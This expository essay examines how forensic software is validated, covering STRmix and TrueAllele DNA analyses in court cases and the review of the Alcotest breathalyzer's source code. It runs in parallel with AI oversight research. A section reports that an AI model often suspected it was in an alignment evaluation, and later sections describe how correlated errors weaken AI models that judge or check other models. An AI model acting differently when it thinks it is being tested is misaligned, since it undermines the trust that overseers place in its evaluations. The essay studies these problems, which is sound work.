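The addendum also advised judges to check whether published studies cover the amount and quality of the DNA, the number of contributors and the suspect's share. A draft federal rule on machine-generated evidence, Rule 707, would likewise have judges look for validation in similar circumstances. The number of mixtures tested isn't enough to show that a study covers a case, because the mixtures may be too alike. PCAST noted that some studies had made all their four- and five-person mixtures from the same set of people, so they showed little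 about how well the program works when other people's alleles overlap.

The design of a test can also make it easier than casework. In some studies of firearms examiners, the gun that had fired each bullet was always among the choices. According to PCAST, these studies underestimated false matches and inconclusive answers more than a hundredfold.

### Replies from developers and laboratories

On the day PCAST's first report came out, the Justice Department complained that the report overlooked numerous published studies of forensic methods. PCAST later received written responses from 26 parties and went through the more than 400 papers they cited, most of which it had already reviewed. In December, the department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer.

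The developers of the two main DNA programs disagreed about whether more tests were needed. At a meeting that PCAST convened, John Buckleton, one of STRmix's creators, accepted that the programs needed testing on different kinds of mixtures. Perlin said that testing was unnecessary because TrueAllele's likelihood-ratio approach mathematically could not implicate anyone wrongly. PCAST was not persuaded. The mathematics holds only if the program's assumptions about stutter and drop-out are right, and only experiments can show that. Perlin's claim is also too strong because even a correct program sometimes gives a stranger a ratio above 1, as TrueAllele did 133 times in the Virginia study.

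Cybergenetics publicly told PCAST that TrueAllele had "extensive validation" and that defendants could try the system for free. One of the validation papers it listed covers mixtures of up to five people, but PCAST's count of four-person mixtures already includes those from that paper.

Some laboratories also objected. The D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report* reports the charge that the PCAST report was scientifically unsound. STRmix's developers responded with data in the 31-laboratory study of 2018. Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016), a blog that indexes the replies, also lists a 2018 letter in which Buckleton and two colleagues argued that STRmix had been validated.

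PCAST based the 20% limit on studies published by 2016 and expected it to change as more appeared. For STRmix it probably has, so a lawyer who cites it today as a fixed property of the software is out of date. But PCAST also wanted studies from groups with no stake in the outcome, and in the 2018 study the developers ran the program themselves.

### A contributor who left 7% of the DNA

The limit became a practical problem in the case of Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon in Michigan. During an argument, a neighbor called 911 and said he had a gun. The police found a pistol in his house, in a chest that belonged to his roommate. The state police laboratory concluded that three people's DNA was on the pistol, and STRmix put their shares at 68%, 25% and 7%. Gissantaner matched the smallest contributor, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million. That contributor had left about 49 picograms of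 DNA, the amount in eight or nine cells.

The trial judge, Janet Neff, appointed two experts. Both thought STRmix reliable in general, but one thought it unreliable for this sample, and Neff excluded the result. In March 2021 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed her ruling. In the court's opinion, *United States v. Gissantaner*, Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton (2021) pointed out that the doubting expert was president of the firm that employed the defense's expert.

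Judge Neff had asked whether anyone other than the developer had adequately tested STRmix. Judge Sutton held that the legal standard is whether a method can be tested, and that disputes over whether the tests were adequate belong in cross-examination.

For the sample itself, Sutton relied mainly on tests of harder samples, reasoning that a program that can analyze a mixture in which someone contributed 3% of the DNA should also manage one in which someone contributed 7%. This is sensible if the tested sample is harder in every respect that matters. The laboratory's study included one mixture in which a person contributed 4% of the DNA and another in which a person left 26 picograms. Neither test is enough by itself, because 4% of a strong sample can be plenty of DNA, and 26 picograms can be half of a weak sample.

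The laboratory's supplementary data included a mixture below Gissantaner's on both measures, at 3.2% and 32 picograms. But the data left out the likelihood ratios and false-positive rates from those tests, so Neff knew that the laboratory had tested a harder mixture but not how STRmix had performed on it. The laboratory also cited a sample from a closed case, at 4% and 10 picograms, although a verdict is weaker evidence of whose DNA is in a sample than a record of the volunteers who supplied it.

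Sutton replied that Rule 702 does not require "unstinting perfection in presenting test results". The government had offered more data, and Neff had turned it down. Sutton also cited the FBI's own tests and the 31-laboratory study, both of which included small contributors, and noted that the defense had produced no study showing that STRmix fails at low levels. It is fair to criticize Neff for refusing the data, but the lack of a defense study counts for less because the burden was on the government.

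STRmix's estimate that a contributor left 7% of the DNA can be reliable even if its results for that contributor are not, because estimating the share is easier than working out the profile. The program can draw on peaks at every locus to estimate the share, but to work out the person's profile it must decide at each locus which faint peaks are real. Neff could therefore trust the 7% estimate and doubt the results for contributors that small without contradiction, though Sutton found this puzzling.

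The opinion also cites a study of 300,000 non-contributors in which STRmix wrongly included about 1%, mostly with low ratios. The 1% is an average over all the mixtures in the study, so the rate for the hardest ones could be higher. Sutton also quoted PCAST's praise of the programs but did not discuss PCAST's 20% limit.

The ruling left the defense with one useful argument, that eight or nine cells could have reached the pistol via the roommate's hands. Sutton said a jury could consider this. Other courts have followed the opinion. In Anderson's case, the Third Circuit agreed with "substantially all" of Sutton's points.

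### Six relatives and one comforter

More tests of the software would not have fixed the main problem in *United States v. Johnston*, a federal case in New York. Prosecutors accused Tyler Johnston of sexually abusing a child, called Jane Doe in court papers, and wanted to show that her DNA was mixed with his semen on a comforter from the family's home. Six relatives used the comforter. *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* (Hausman, Pollock and colleagues, 2025), a brief for three organizations supporting the defense, describes how an army laboratory tested the comforter.

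The laboratory found 45 stains, six of which were positive in two preliminary tests for semen. Five of those six held DNA from three people, and the sixth held DNA from four. The analyst used STRmix to compare two hypotheses about each stain. Under the first, the DNA came from Johnston, Monica Johnston and the child. Under the second, it came from Monica Johnston and two unknown people unrelated to the family. For the four-person stain, each hypothesis included one more unknown person. Every ratio was at least one quintillion, a 1 followed by 18 zeros.

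Nobody in the case had suggested that two strangers left the stains. The plausible alternatives were other members of the family, and relatives share so many alleles that this can change a ratio enormously. Take again the bloodstain with alleles at frequencies of 0.10 and 0.05, which gave a ratio of 100 against an unrelated stranger. Now let the alternative be the suspect's brother. Two brothers inherit the same pair from their parents a quarter of the time, share one inherited allele half the time, and share neither a quarter of the time. If they share one, the brother's other allele still has to match by chance, with an average probability of 0.075. The probability that he has the same pair is

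¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.075 + ¼ × 0.01 = 0.29

so the ratio falls from 100 to about 3.4. Over 15 such loci, it falls from a 1 followed by 30 zeros to roughly 100 million. That is still strong evidence, but it comes from a clean sample.

Mixtures of relatives' DNA are harder to interpret. Two of the other children were the biological children of Tyler and Monica Johnston, so apart from rare mutations, they had inherited every allele from one parent or the other. A stain with both parents' DNA already contains all of those alleles, so only the peak heights can indicate whether a child left DNA as well.

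The ratio also combined two claims, one about Johnston and one about the child. Write T for Tyler Johnston, M for Monica Johnston, D for the child, U for an unknown person and E for the measured peaks. The ratio for a three-person stain then splits into two factors:

Pr(E|T,M,D) ÷ Pr(E|M,U,U) = [Pr(E|T,M,D) ÷ Pr(E|T,M,U)] × [Pr(E|T,M,U) ÷ Pr(E|M,U,U)]

The last factor measures the evidence that Johnston's DNA was on a comforter he slept under every night. The combined number doesn't show how much of it comes from that factor. If that factor were a quadrillion, a total of one quintillion would leave a ratio of only 1,000 for the child.

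The laboratory's case manager had warned that relatives would complicate the analysis and asked for DNA samples from all the children in the household, but never received them. STRmix has a feature for related contributors, but the laboratory had not validated it and so could not use it. A laboratory that had validated the feature could have used the same data to answer a better question. The government's second expert, Kalafut, who had worked on the validation of STRmix, agreed at the hearing that a ratio is meaningful only if the analyst takes the relevant facts of the case into account.

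In March 2025 the judge excluded the results. According to Hausman and colleagues, the judge found them unreliable because the laboratory's capability had gaps, the government had failed to supply information, and testing six relatives was unusually complex. The judge also held that the results would unfairly prejudice a jury and were irrelevant, since neither side disputed that the DNA of Johnston, Monica Johnston and the child was on their own comforter. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, and the appeal was pending when the defense groups filed their brief in December 2025. Even if that court accepts Sutton's view of testing, it would have to consider relevance separately, because an accurate ratio would not show how or when the child's DNA got on the comforter.

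### Training on easy problems and using the model on hard ones

AI developers take a similar step when they train a model on problems that people can grade and then rely on it for problems that people can't. To study this, researchers choose hard problems whose answers they know, keep those answers out of training, and use them to score the trained model.

Early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions, such as grade-school science, and tested them on harder ones, up to college level. The models usually improved 70% to 100% as much as they did when trained on hard questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a model to grade solutions to easier mathematics problems and found that using it to pick the best of many attempts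 at harder ones still helped.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a supervisor that makes mistakes. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, errors included. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the strong one had made up:

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

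The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the strong model has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4's confidence in its own answers. In predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, plain training on the weaker model's labels recovered only about 10%.

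Burns and colleagues warned that their setup might make the method look better than it is. The strong models had already read many examples of people doing the tested tasks, and such examples may not exist for tasks beyond human ability. A future model may also learn to copy its human supervisors' mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, later found less encouraging results when they ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had done on them, instead of by human opinion. Training on easy questions did not consistently improve results on hard ones, nor did training on hard questions consistently help with easy ones. The earlier success may be partly because people and models often find different questions hard.

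In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude models develop better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one. Human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap between the two after a week of work on existing methods, and Claude's best method recovered 97%. On new tasks, the same method recovered 94% in mathematics but only 47% in coding, and when Anthropic tried it on a production model, it found no statistically significant gain. A laboratory could face the same problem if it validated STRmix on one set of donors and then used it on a different family.

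DNA laboratories have an advantage over AI developers in building hard tests. They can dilute a mixture until the software fails and still know the answer, because they know whose DNA went in. An AI developer can do something similar by planting a subtle fault in a large program and checking whether the model finds it, but this tests only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

### Models that suspect a test

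A breath machine measures alcohol the same way whether an inspector or a suspect blows into it. Programming it to do otherwise would take deliberate fraud, like that of the Volkswagen engineers whose software detected emissions tests. Testers of DNA programs can likewise assume that a program treats a mixture of volunteers' DNA the same way as a mixture found on a gun.

AI models can infer that they may be in a test from the wording of a task or from details that seem staged. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

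A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, so the figure alone doesn't show that the model behaved better because of it. The suspicion would also matter less if it were just as common in ordinary use, since the model could not then tell a test from ordinary use. But a tester who sees such a model behave well has to rule out that it did so because it suspected a test. That explanation never arises with a breath machine, and making the test problems harder doesn't rule it out.

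## Running several independent programs on the same evidence

Known-answer tests can't use the disputed sample, because nobody knows the right answer for it, but a second program can analyze it. If two teams that never worked together wrote programs that give similar likelihood ratios for the DNA on a gun, one programmer's mistake probably didn't produce the result.

The value of this agreement depends on how often both programs make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this in a study of AI models that check claims. Suppose one checker wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims, and another wrongly accepts a share p₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated. The share of false claims that both accept is

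p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their mistakes raises this to about 2.5%. In the worst case, the weaker checker repeats every mistake of the better one, so both accept 5% of false claims and the weaker checker catches nothing that the better one missed.

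Different DNA programs can make the same mistake if their developers made the same wrong assumption, for example about how often alleles drop out. They can also all give wrong results if they receive the same bad input, such as data from a swapped tube or an incorrect number of contributors.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers hoped to make software safer with N-version programming. Separate teams write their own versions of a program, and the system runs them all at once and takes the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. The method assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

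Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

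Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of their programs. More than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone,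 or that testing may remove individual slips and leave the common misconceptions. If testing works that way, two well-validated DNA programs could have few faults left and still share many of them.

A second program may still be useful, since two or more of the 27 programs failed in only about 0.13% of the cases. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They tested just one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines.

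### STRmix and EuroForMix on known mixtures

In the NIST study *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021) examined how often two DNA programs agree when they get the same data. They ran STRmix and an open-source program called EuroForMix on 428 mixtures of DNA from two to four people. STRmix samples many possible explanations of the peaks in the DNA data, while EuroForMix looks for the settings that fit them best. They gave both programs the same peaks, the same hypotheses and the true number of contributors. They made 1,257 comparisons with people who had contributed to the mixtures and 1,257 with people who had not.

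The programs were about equally good overall at separating contributors from non-contributors, but they tended to make different kinds of errors. STRmix gave 26 contributors a ratio below 1, compared with 6 for EuroForMix. EuroForMix gave 209 non-contributors a ratio above 1, compared with 17 for STRmix. Those false inclusions were mostly weak.

In 53 (about 4%) of the comparisons with true contributors, the two ratios differed by a factor of 1,000 or more. Riman and colleagues looked for the reasons, and the table gives four of their examples. The last column shows what happened when they corrected the problem and reran the program.

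| Reason for the gap | STRmix | EuroForMix | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix's random sampling had not run long enough | 0 | 4 × 10²⁷ | STRmix: 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Two false peaks remained in the data | 0.05 | 13,000 | STRmix: 6; EuroForMix: 40,000 |
| EuroForMix took a stutter peak for a real allele | 3 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²¹ | EuroForMix: 1 × 10²⁶ |
| The models handled a missing allele differently | 4,000 | 200 billion | No correction |

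The first example best supports using a second program. STRmix had excluded a true contributor because one locus gave a ratio of zero, although almost all the others supported inclusion. An analyst who checked each locus might have caught this without EuroForMix, but the difference between the two programs' results made it easy to notice.

In the last example, the contributor had left only 15 picograms of degraded DNA, and one of his alleles had dropped out at a locus. STRmix gave little weight to the explanation that included the missing allele. Nobody had made an obvious mistake to correct. Both programs correctly supported including him, so knowing that he contributed doesn't show which ratio was better. Judging the size of a ratio requires results from many samples, which can show whether people who didn't contribute get high ratios more often than they should.

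The programs also shared an error. The highest ratio for a non-contributor was 587 in STRmix and 167 in EuroForMix, and both came from the same four-person mixture. Any program that interprets the peaks correctly will make a stranger look like a contributor if that person shares many alleles with the mixture by chance.

*A comparison of likelihood ratios obtained from EuroForMix and STRmix™* (2021), written partly by developers of both programs, covered 129 mixtures from the same public collection. For known contributors without rare alleles, the two programs' ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other in 84% of comparisons.

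### Drug packages in California

In a federal drug case in California, results from two programs both favored the defendant, but by very different amounts. The defendant had asked for DNA tests on the drug packages. For one plastic bag, STRmix calculated that the data were 24 times more probable if he had not contributed DNA than if he had. TrueAllele gave a figure of 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. The prosecution then asked the judge to exclude the DNA evidence and took advice from William Thompson.

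The gap matters even though both results favored the defendant. If the other evidence had put the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of his DNA being on the bag, STRmix's figure would have reduced them to about 4 to 1, still in favor. TrueAllele's lowest figure would have changed them to 12,000 to 1 against.

In *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, Thompson (2023) compared the two analyses locus by locus. He traced the difference in results to the programs' modeling choices, the shares of DNA they assigned to each contributor, and the thresholds below which they ignored peaks. He also faulted TrueAllele for using an "ad hoc procedure" to set the ratio at some loci.

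The developers of both programs attribute most of the difference to the thresholds. The laboratory ignored peaks below 40 units for STRmix, while the cutoff for TrueAllele was about 10. In the letter *Commentary on: Thompson WC*, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) report that TrueAllele therefore used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24, which was too few to work out each person's share of a two-person mixture. They also say that the procedure Thompson called ad hoc came from a validation study.

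To test the explanation, Perlin and his co-authors ran STRmix at ten thresholds from 0 to 90 units. At 90 units, the evidence against contribution was only 3.35 to 1. At 20 units it was 30.5 million to 1, and at 10 units 4.8 million to 1, which is within TrueAllele's range. They concluded that more data gave more information. Their results broadly support this, although lowering the threshold from 20 units to 10 added 16 peaks and made the evidence about six times weaker.

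*Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023), by STRmix's developers, reports a similar result. Lowering the threshold to 25 units raised STRmix's figure to about 125,000. When the developers also assumed three contributors instead of two, it fell to 20. They saw no sign of a third person in the data, but the drop shows how much a single setting can change the result.

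Thompson recommended that analysts routinely repeat such analyses at different thresholds and report any large differences. STRmix's developers objected that this leaves an analyst with several numbers and no way to know which is best, since the extra peaks may be noise. They also warned against "LR shopping", which means choosing a setting for the likelihood ratio it produces. Their warning is fair, but a laboratory could prevent this by choosing the reruns in advance and reporting all of them. The jury would then learn that a ratio reported as 24 could have been 30 million at a different threshold.

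Cybergenetics (2023) concluded that "both programs were right", because they used different methods and data. Each calculation may be right, but a court still wouldn't know how much weight to give the evidence. The judge in California never ruled on the question. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge, and the defendant accepted a plea agreement in March 2023.

### The Hillary case

In *New York v. Hillary*, a 2016 murder case, the two programs differed on whether DNA from under the victim's fingernails implicated the defendant at all. STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favor of Hillary being a contributor, while TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match.

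These figures come from a footnote in *Comments arising*, which gives an email from Perlin as its only source for TrueAllele. According to the email, the second contributor's DNA was degraded and made up about 5% of the sample, with many alleles apparently missing. Some loci suggested a match, but in most runs the others outweighed them. STRmix's developers think TrueAllele's lower threshold is a plausible reason for the difference. Both companies published reruns for the California case, but nobody seems to have published the reruns that would test this explanation.

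The footnote also corrects PCAST, which had cited a newspaper article for the disagreement in its addendum. The article doesn't mention either program's results.

### Five more programs in Anderson's case

In Anderson's case, Cybergenetics used five programs made by other developers to compare his DNA profile with the one from the gun. According to Bove, each gave a ratio similar to TrueAllele's 11.5 trillion. He counted this as evidence that TrueAllele had been tested. The government had also disclosed the results to the defense.

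The agreement is evidence against a programming fault in TrueAllele, because five programs written by other people would be unlikely to match a ratio that a fault had inflated a billionfold. It is weaker evidence that TrueAllele's model is right, because the programs may make similar assumptions about how DNA samples behave. Comparing the programs can't reveal a mistake in the state police laboratory, since they all started from the laboratory's profiles.

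It also matters that Cybergenetics ran all five programs, because the California reruns show that the person who sets the threshold and the number of contributors can change a ratio by a factor of millions. Nothing in Bove's opinion suggests that Cybergenetics chose settings to make the programs agree, but the opinion doesn't give the settings or the five ratios. A comparison run by the defense, or by a laboratory that chose its settings before seeing TrueAllele's answer, would have been stronger evidence.

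Bove added that the defense could have compared TrueAllele's documentation with the easily obtained source code of the other programs. That comparison might reveal differences between the methods, but it would not reveal a fault that exists only in TrueAllele's code.

### What a court can learn from a disagreement

STRmix's developers find most comparisons of programs frustrating, and they explain why with an analogy from the forensic scientist Charles Berger. If two weather forecasters disagree, we learn only that forecasts can differ. It helps much more to know that one of them was right on 90% of the last 1,000 days and the other on 50%.

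A disagreement between programs doesn't show which one to believe, but it does show a judge how much the result depends on the choice of program. If one reports 4,000 and another 200 billion, that choice alone can change the evidence by a factor of tens of millions. Programs that share assumptions can also be wrong in the same direction, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the gap between their results.

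When programs disagree, it helps to look for the cause, as Riman and colleagues did. If someone left a false peak in the data, the laboratory can remove it and run the programs again. If the difference comes from the programs' models, the court needs to know how each program has performed on similar samples. Without that record, it can at least avoid treating either number as exact. After four programs gave ratios that differed by four orders of magnitude on the same samples, German forensic experts advised calling any ratio below one million inconclusive. STRmix's result in the Hillary case would be inconclusive under that rule.

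### AI models that check other AI models

AI developers often use one language model to check another's answers, because people are slower and more expensive. This works best if the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those with different designs from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. The models in both studies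 are now old, but this trend gives little reason to expect newer ones to make more varied mistakes.

The overlap distorts grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for actual accuracy. Using a judge model from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent assessment.

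Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. He estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct. People often disagree on some of the questions, so the 90.9% figure may be higher for clearer ones.

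AI models can also make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Voting did better when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). The AI systems wrote the anti-missile program in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the entry tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115. Many versions made the same geometric mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

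Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But 27 of the 48 versions never failed on their own, and 10,296 of the 11,844 groups contained at least two of them, enough to win every vote. Most of these groups therefore avoided failure because their members were reliable, and only about 1,500 did so because of voting.

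If the two checkers from the earlier example, with error rates of 10% and 5%, made unrelated mistakes, the weaker one would reject 90% of the false claims that the better one accepts. At a correlation of 0.3, it would reject only about half. People who looked only at the disagreements would never see the rest. Methods in which AI models argue against each other also depend on one model detecting what the other missed.

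Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false. When they read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activity, and rose slightly with another. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore matter more than choosing one from a different company.

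They also found a way to catch some shared mistakes without knowing the answers. They gave each model pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must have made the same error. The check misses cases where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because those answers are consistent.

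## What code review and calibration records showed about breath-testing machines

A second program can reveal an error in the first, but finding the faulty line requires reading the source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. One of the most detailed public accounts of such a review concerns the Alcotest, the breath-testing machine in *State v. Chun*. Two outside firms examined its code for the New Jersey Supreme Court, and Hoens describes each fault they found.

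### How the defense got the code

The case began when twenty drivers in Middlesex County challenged their breath tests. The court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hear the evidence and report his findings. In February 2006, according to *Judge releases findings regarding Alcotest DWI machine* (2007), he ordered the state to lend three machines to the defense lawyers and a fourth to the state bar association.

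The defense had Alcotest machines but not their code, because Draeger, the German company that makes them, was not a party to the case and refused to release it. King had to rely on "black box" testing, in which an examiner gives the machine vapor with a known amount of alcohol and looks only at the reading. In February 2007, after four months of testimony, he found the machine reliable.

Hoens saw "considerable force" in the argument that if a machine reads known samples correctly, it hardly matters how. But these readings could convict people without other proof. When Draeger joined the case that spring, the New Jersey Supreme Court sent it back to King so that experts could read the code. The court's order in *State v. Chun* gave the software firm 90 days from receiving the code to report. According to Slashdot, the reviewers were Base One, for the defense, and SysTest, for Draeger.

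### Six readings and room for four

Each breath gives an infrared and a fuel-cell reading, so two breaths give four readings. If they agree closely enough, the machine reports the lowest and drops everything after the second decimal place, so 0.079 becomes 0.07. If they don't agree, the driver blows a third time, for a total of six readings.

To find the lowest reading, the program copied the readings into a temporary list, but the programmer had reserved room for only four. With six readings, the program wrote past the end of the list into memory reserved for something else, a fault called a buffer overflow. The third fuel-cell reading survived intact elsewhere in memory, but the second did not. If the second was the lowest of the six, the program reported the next lowest instead.

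Take an invented driver with these readings:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| Second | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.083 | 0.081 |

The readings from the first two breaths are too far apart, so the machine requires a third breath. The second and third agree, and the lowest of their four readings is 0.079. The machine should report 0.07, which is under the legal limit of 0.08. But it has lost the 0.079 reading, so it uses the next lowest, 0.081, and reports 0.08, which is enough for a conviction.

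The overflow made only the final figure wrong. The printout listed all six readings correctly to three decimal places, so anyone could redo the last step by hand. For this driver, the first breath doesn't agree with either of the others, so its readings are excluded. The four readings from the second and third breaths average 0.08125. The court allowed readings to differ from the average by 0.005 or 5% of the average, whichever was greater, which here gives a range of 0.07625 to 0.08625. All four readings are within that range, so the correct result is the lowest, 0.079, reported as 0.07.

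King had suggested either rejecting or recalculating every three-breath result. The court chose recalculation, attached a worksheet, and ordered the state to review every pending three-breath case.

Bruce Geller, an expert for Draeger, identified the overflow. Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the code, then explained it, admitted he had introduced it, and supplied the formula for correcting it. A company's experts and programmers may know best where to look for faults in its product, even though the company has a reason to keep quiet about them.

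Tests with solutions of known alcohol concentration would not have exposed this fault, because they check whether the machine measures a vapor correctly, and it did. The error occurred afterwards, when the software selected among six readings, and only for drivers who blew three times.

### A setting that hid the overflow

Few drivers in Middlesex County blew three times, because of a separate mistake. New Jersey had long required the results of two breaths to fall within 0.01 of each other. A lower court inadvertently doubled the permitted range when it described this rule. Thomas Brettell, who directed the state's forensic laboratory, knew the court's arithmetic was wrong, but the state had Draeger reprogram the machine to use the wider range. He said the change would match other states' programs and address complaints about how often the machine required a third breath.

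It certainly reduced third breaths. In the town of Pennsauken, where the earlier software used the narrower range, about 5% of drivers had needed one. In Middlesex County, third breaths almost disappeared.

The supreme court thought this was unfair to drivers, since a third breath might have cleared some of them or exposed a faulty machine. It gave an example with readings of 0.089 and 0.080 on the first breath and 0.091 and 0.084 on the second. They average 0.086, so the acceptable range is 0.081 to 0.091, and the 0.080 falls outside it. The machine had accepted tests like this one, and the court barred prosecutors from using them to prove that a driver was over the limit.

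King had recommended a narrower range in his first report, before any outsider had read the code. A reviewer who compared the code with the state's instructions would have found no discrepancy, because the state had asked for the wrong range.

### A formula that both reviewers missed

Near the end of his testimony, Shaffer mentioned a formula that neither independent reviewer had noticed. It corrects for the fuel cell's aging. A new cell reacts to alcohol with a sharp burst of current, and an old one with a longer, weaker flow. The total is the same, but the machine stops measuring before the weaker flow ends, so an old cell reads too low.

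When the machine detects this drift on its known solution, it raises the fuel-cell readings for the driver's breath by up to a quarter of the gap between them and the infrared readings. If the infrared reading is 0.084 and the fuel-cell reading is 0.079, the gap is 0.005. Adding a quarter of that, 0.00125, raises the fuel-cell reading to just over 0.080 and the reported result from 0.07 to 0.08.

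Hoens accepted the formula because it compensates for a real error and makes up only part of the shortfall. That reasonably answers the objection that it inflates results. But Draeger had promoted the two measurements as "completely independent", and some of the state's witnesses had relied on that claim. If the machine moves one reading towards the other, their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right. The effect is limited because the formula closes at most a quarter of the gap between the readings.

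The defendants asked what else the reviewers might have missed. The court was not worried, first because the machine had read known solutions correctly, which the court reasoned it would not have done with a fundamental defect. Second, the fuel-cell reading was sometimes higher than the infrared one, so the program could not simply be raising the fuel-cell reading to match. The second reason answers that suspicion well, but the first is weaker because the machine had also passed its known-solution tests while the overflow was in its code.

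### Thousands of alleged faults

The defense's expert told the court that the code contained thousands of programming errors. He called its style outdated and said that it followed no recognizable design standard and let too many parts of the program change the same variables. According to Slashdot, SysTest agreed that the code followed no defined standard and found that it had grown complicated over many revisions.

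The court treated these complaints as stylistic or theoretical. Of the four main issues, it found that only the overflow could produce a wrong report. The drift formula was one of the other three. Another was a formula for the infrared reading, which the program updates every quarter of a second by averaging the result so far with the latest measurement:

new result = (previous result + latest measurement) ÷ 2

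The last measurement therefore counts for half of the final result, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. A breath has to last at least 4.5 seconds, and the final second supplies about 94% of the result. The defendants said that this exaggerates readings, since alcohol concentration rises as a person exhales. The court answered that the last air comes from deepest in the lungs and best reflects the alcohol in the blood. (It also conceded that the formula is not technically a weighted average, but it is one, because the weights add up to 1.)

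The fourth issue was a disabled safety feature, meant to shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. The experts mostly agreed that without this feature, such an error would freeze the machine, which would stop the test but not produce a false result. The court ordered the state to have the feature turned back on.

Hoens wrote that the record left the court "confident that its errors have been revealed". The review justified some confidence, but not quite that much, because the drift formula came out only through the programmer's own testimony. The court was better justified in asking which faults could change a result, since a count of thousands doesn't show that. The one fault that mattered was a list that was two places too short.

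### Massachusetts and a scan of the code

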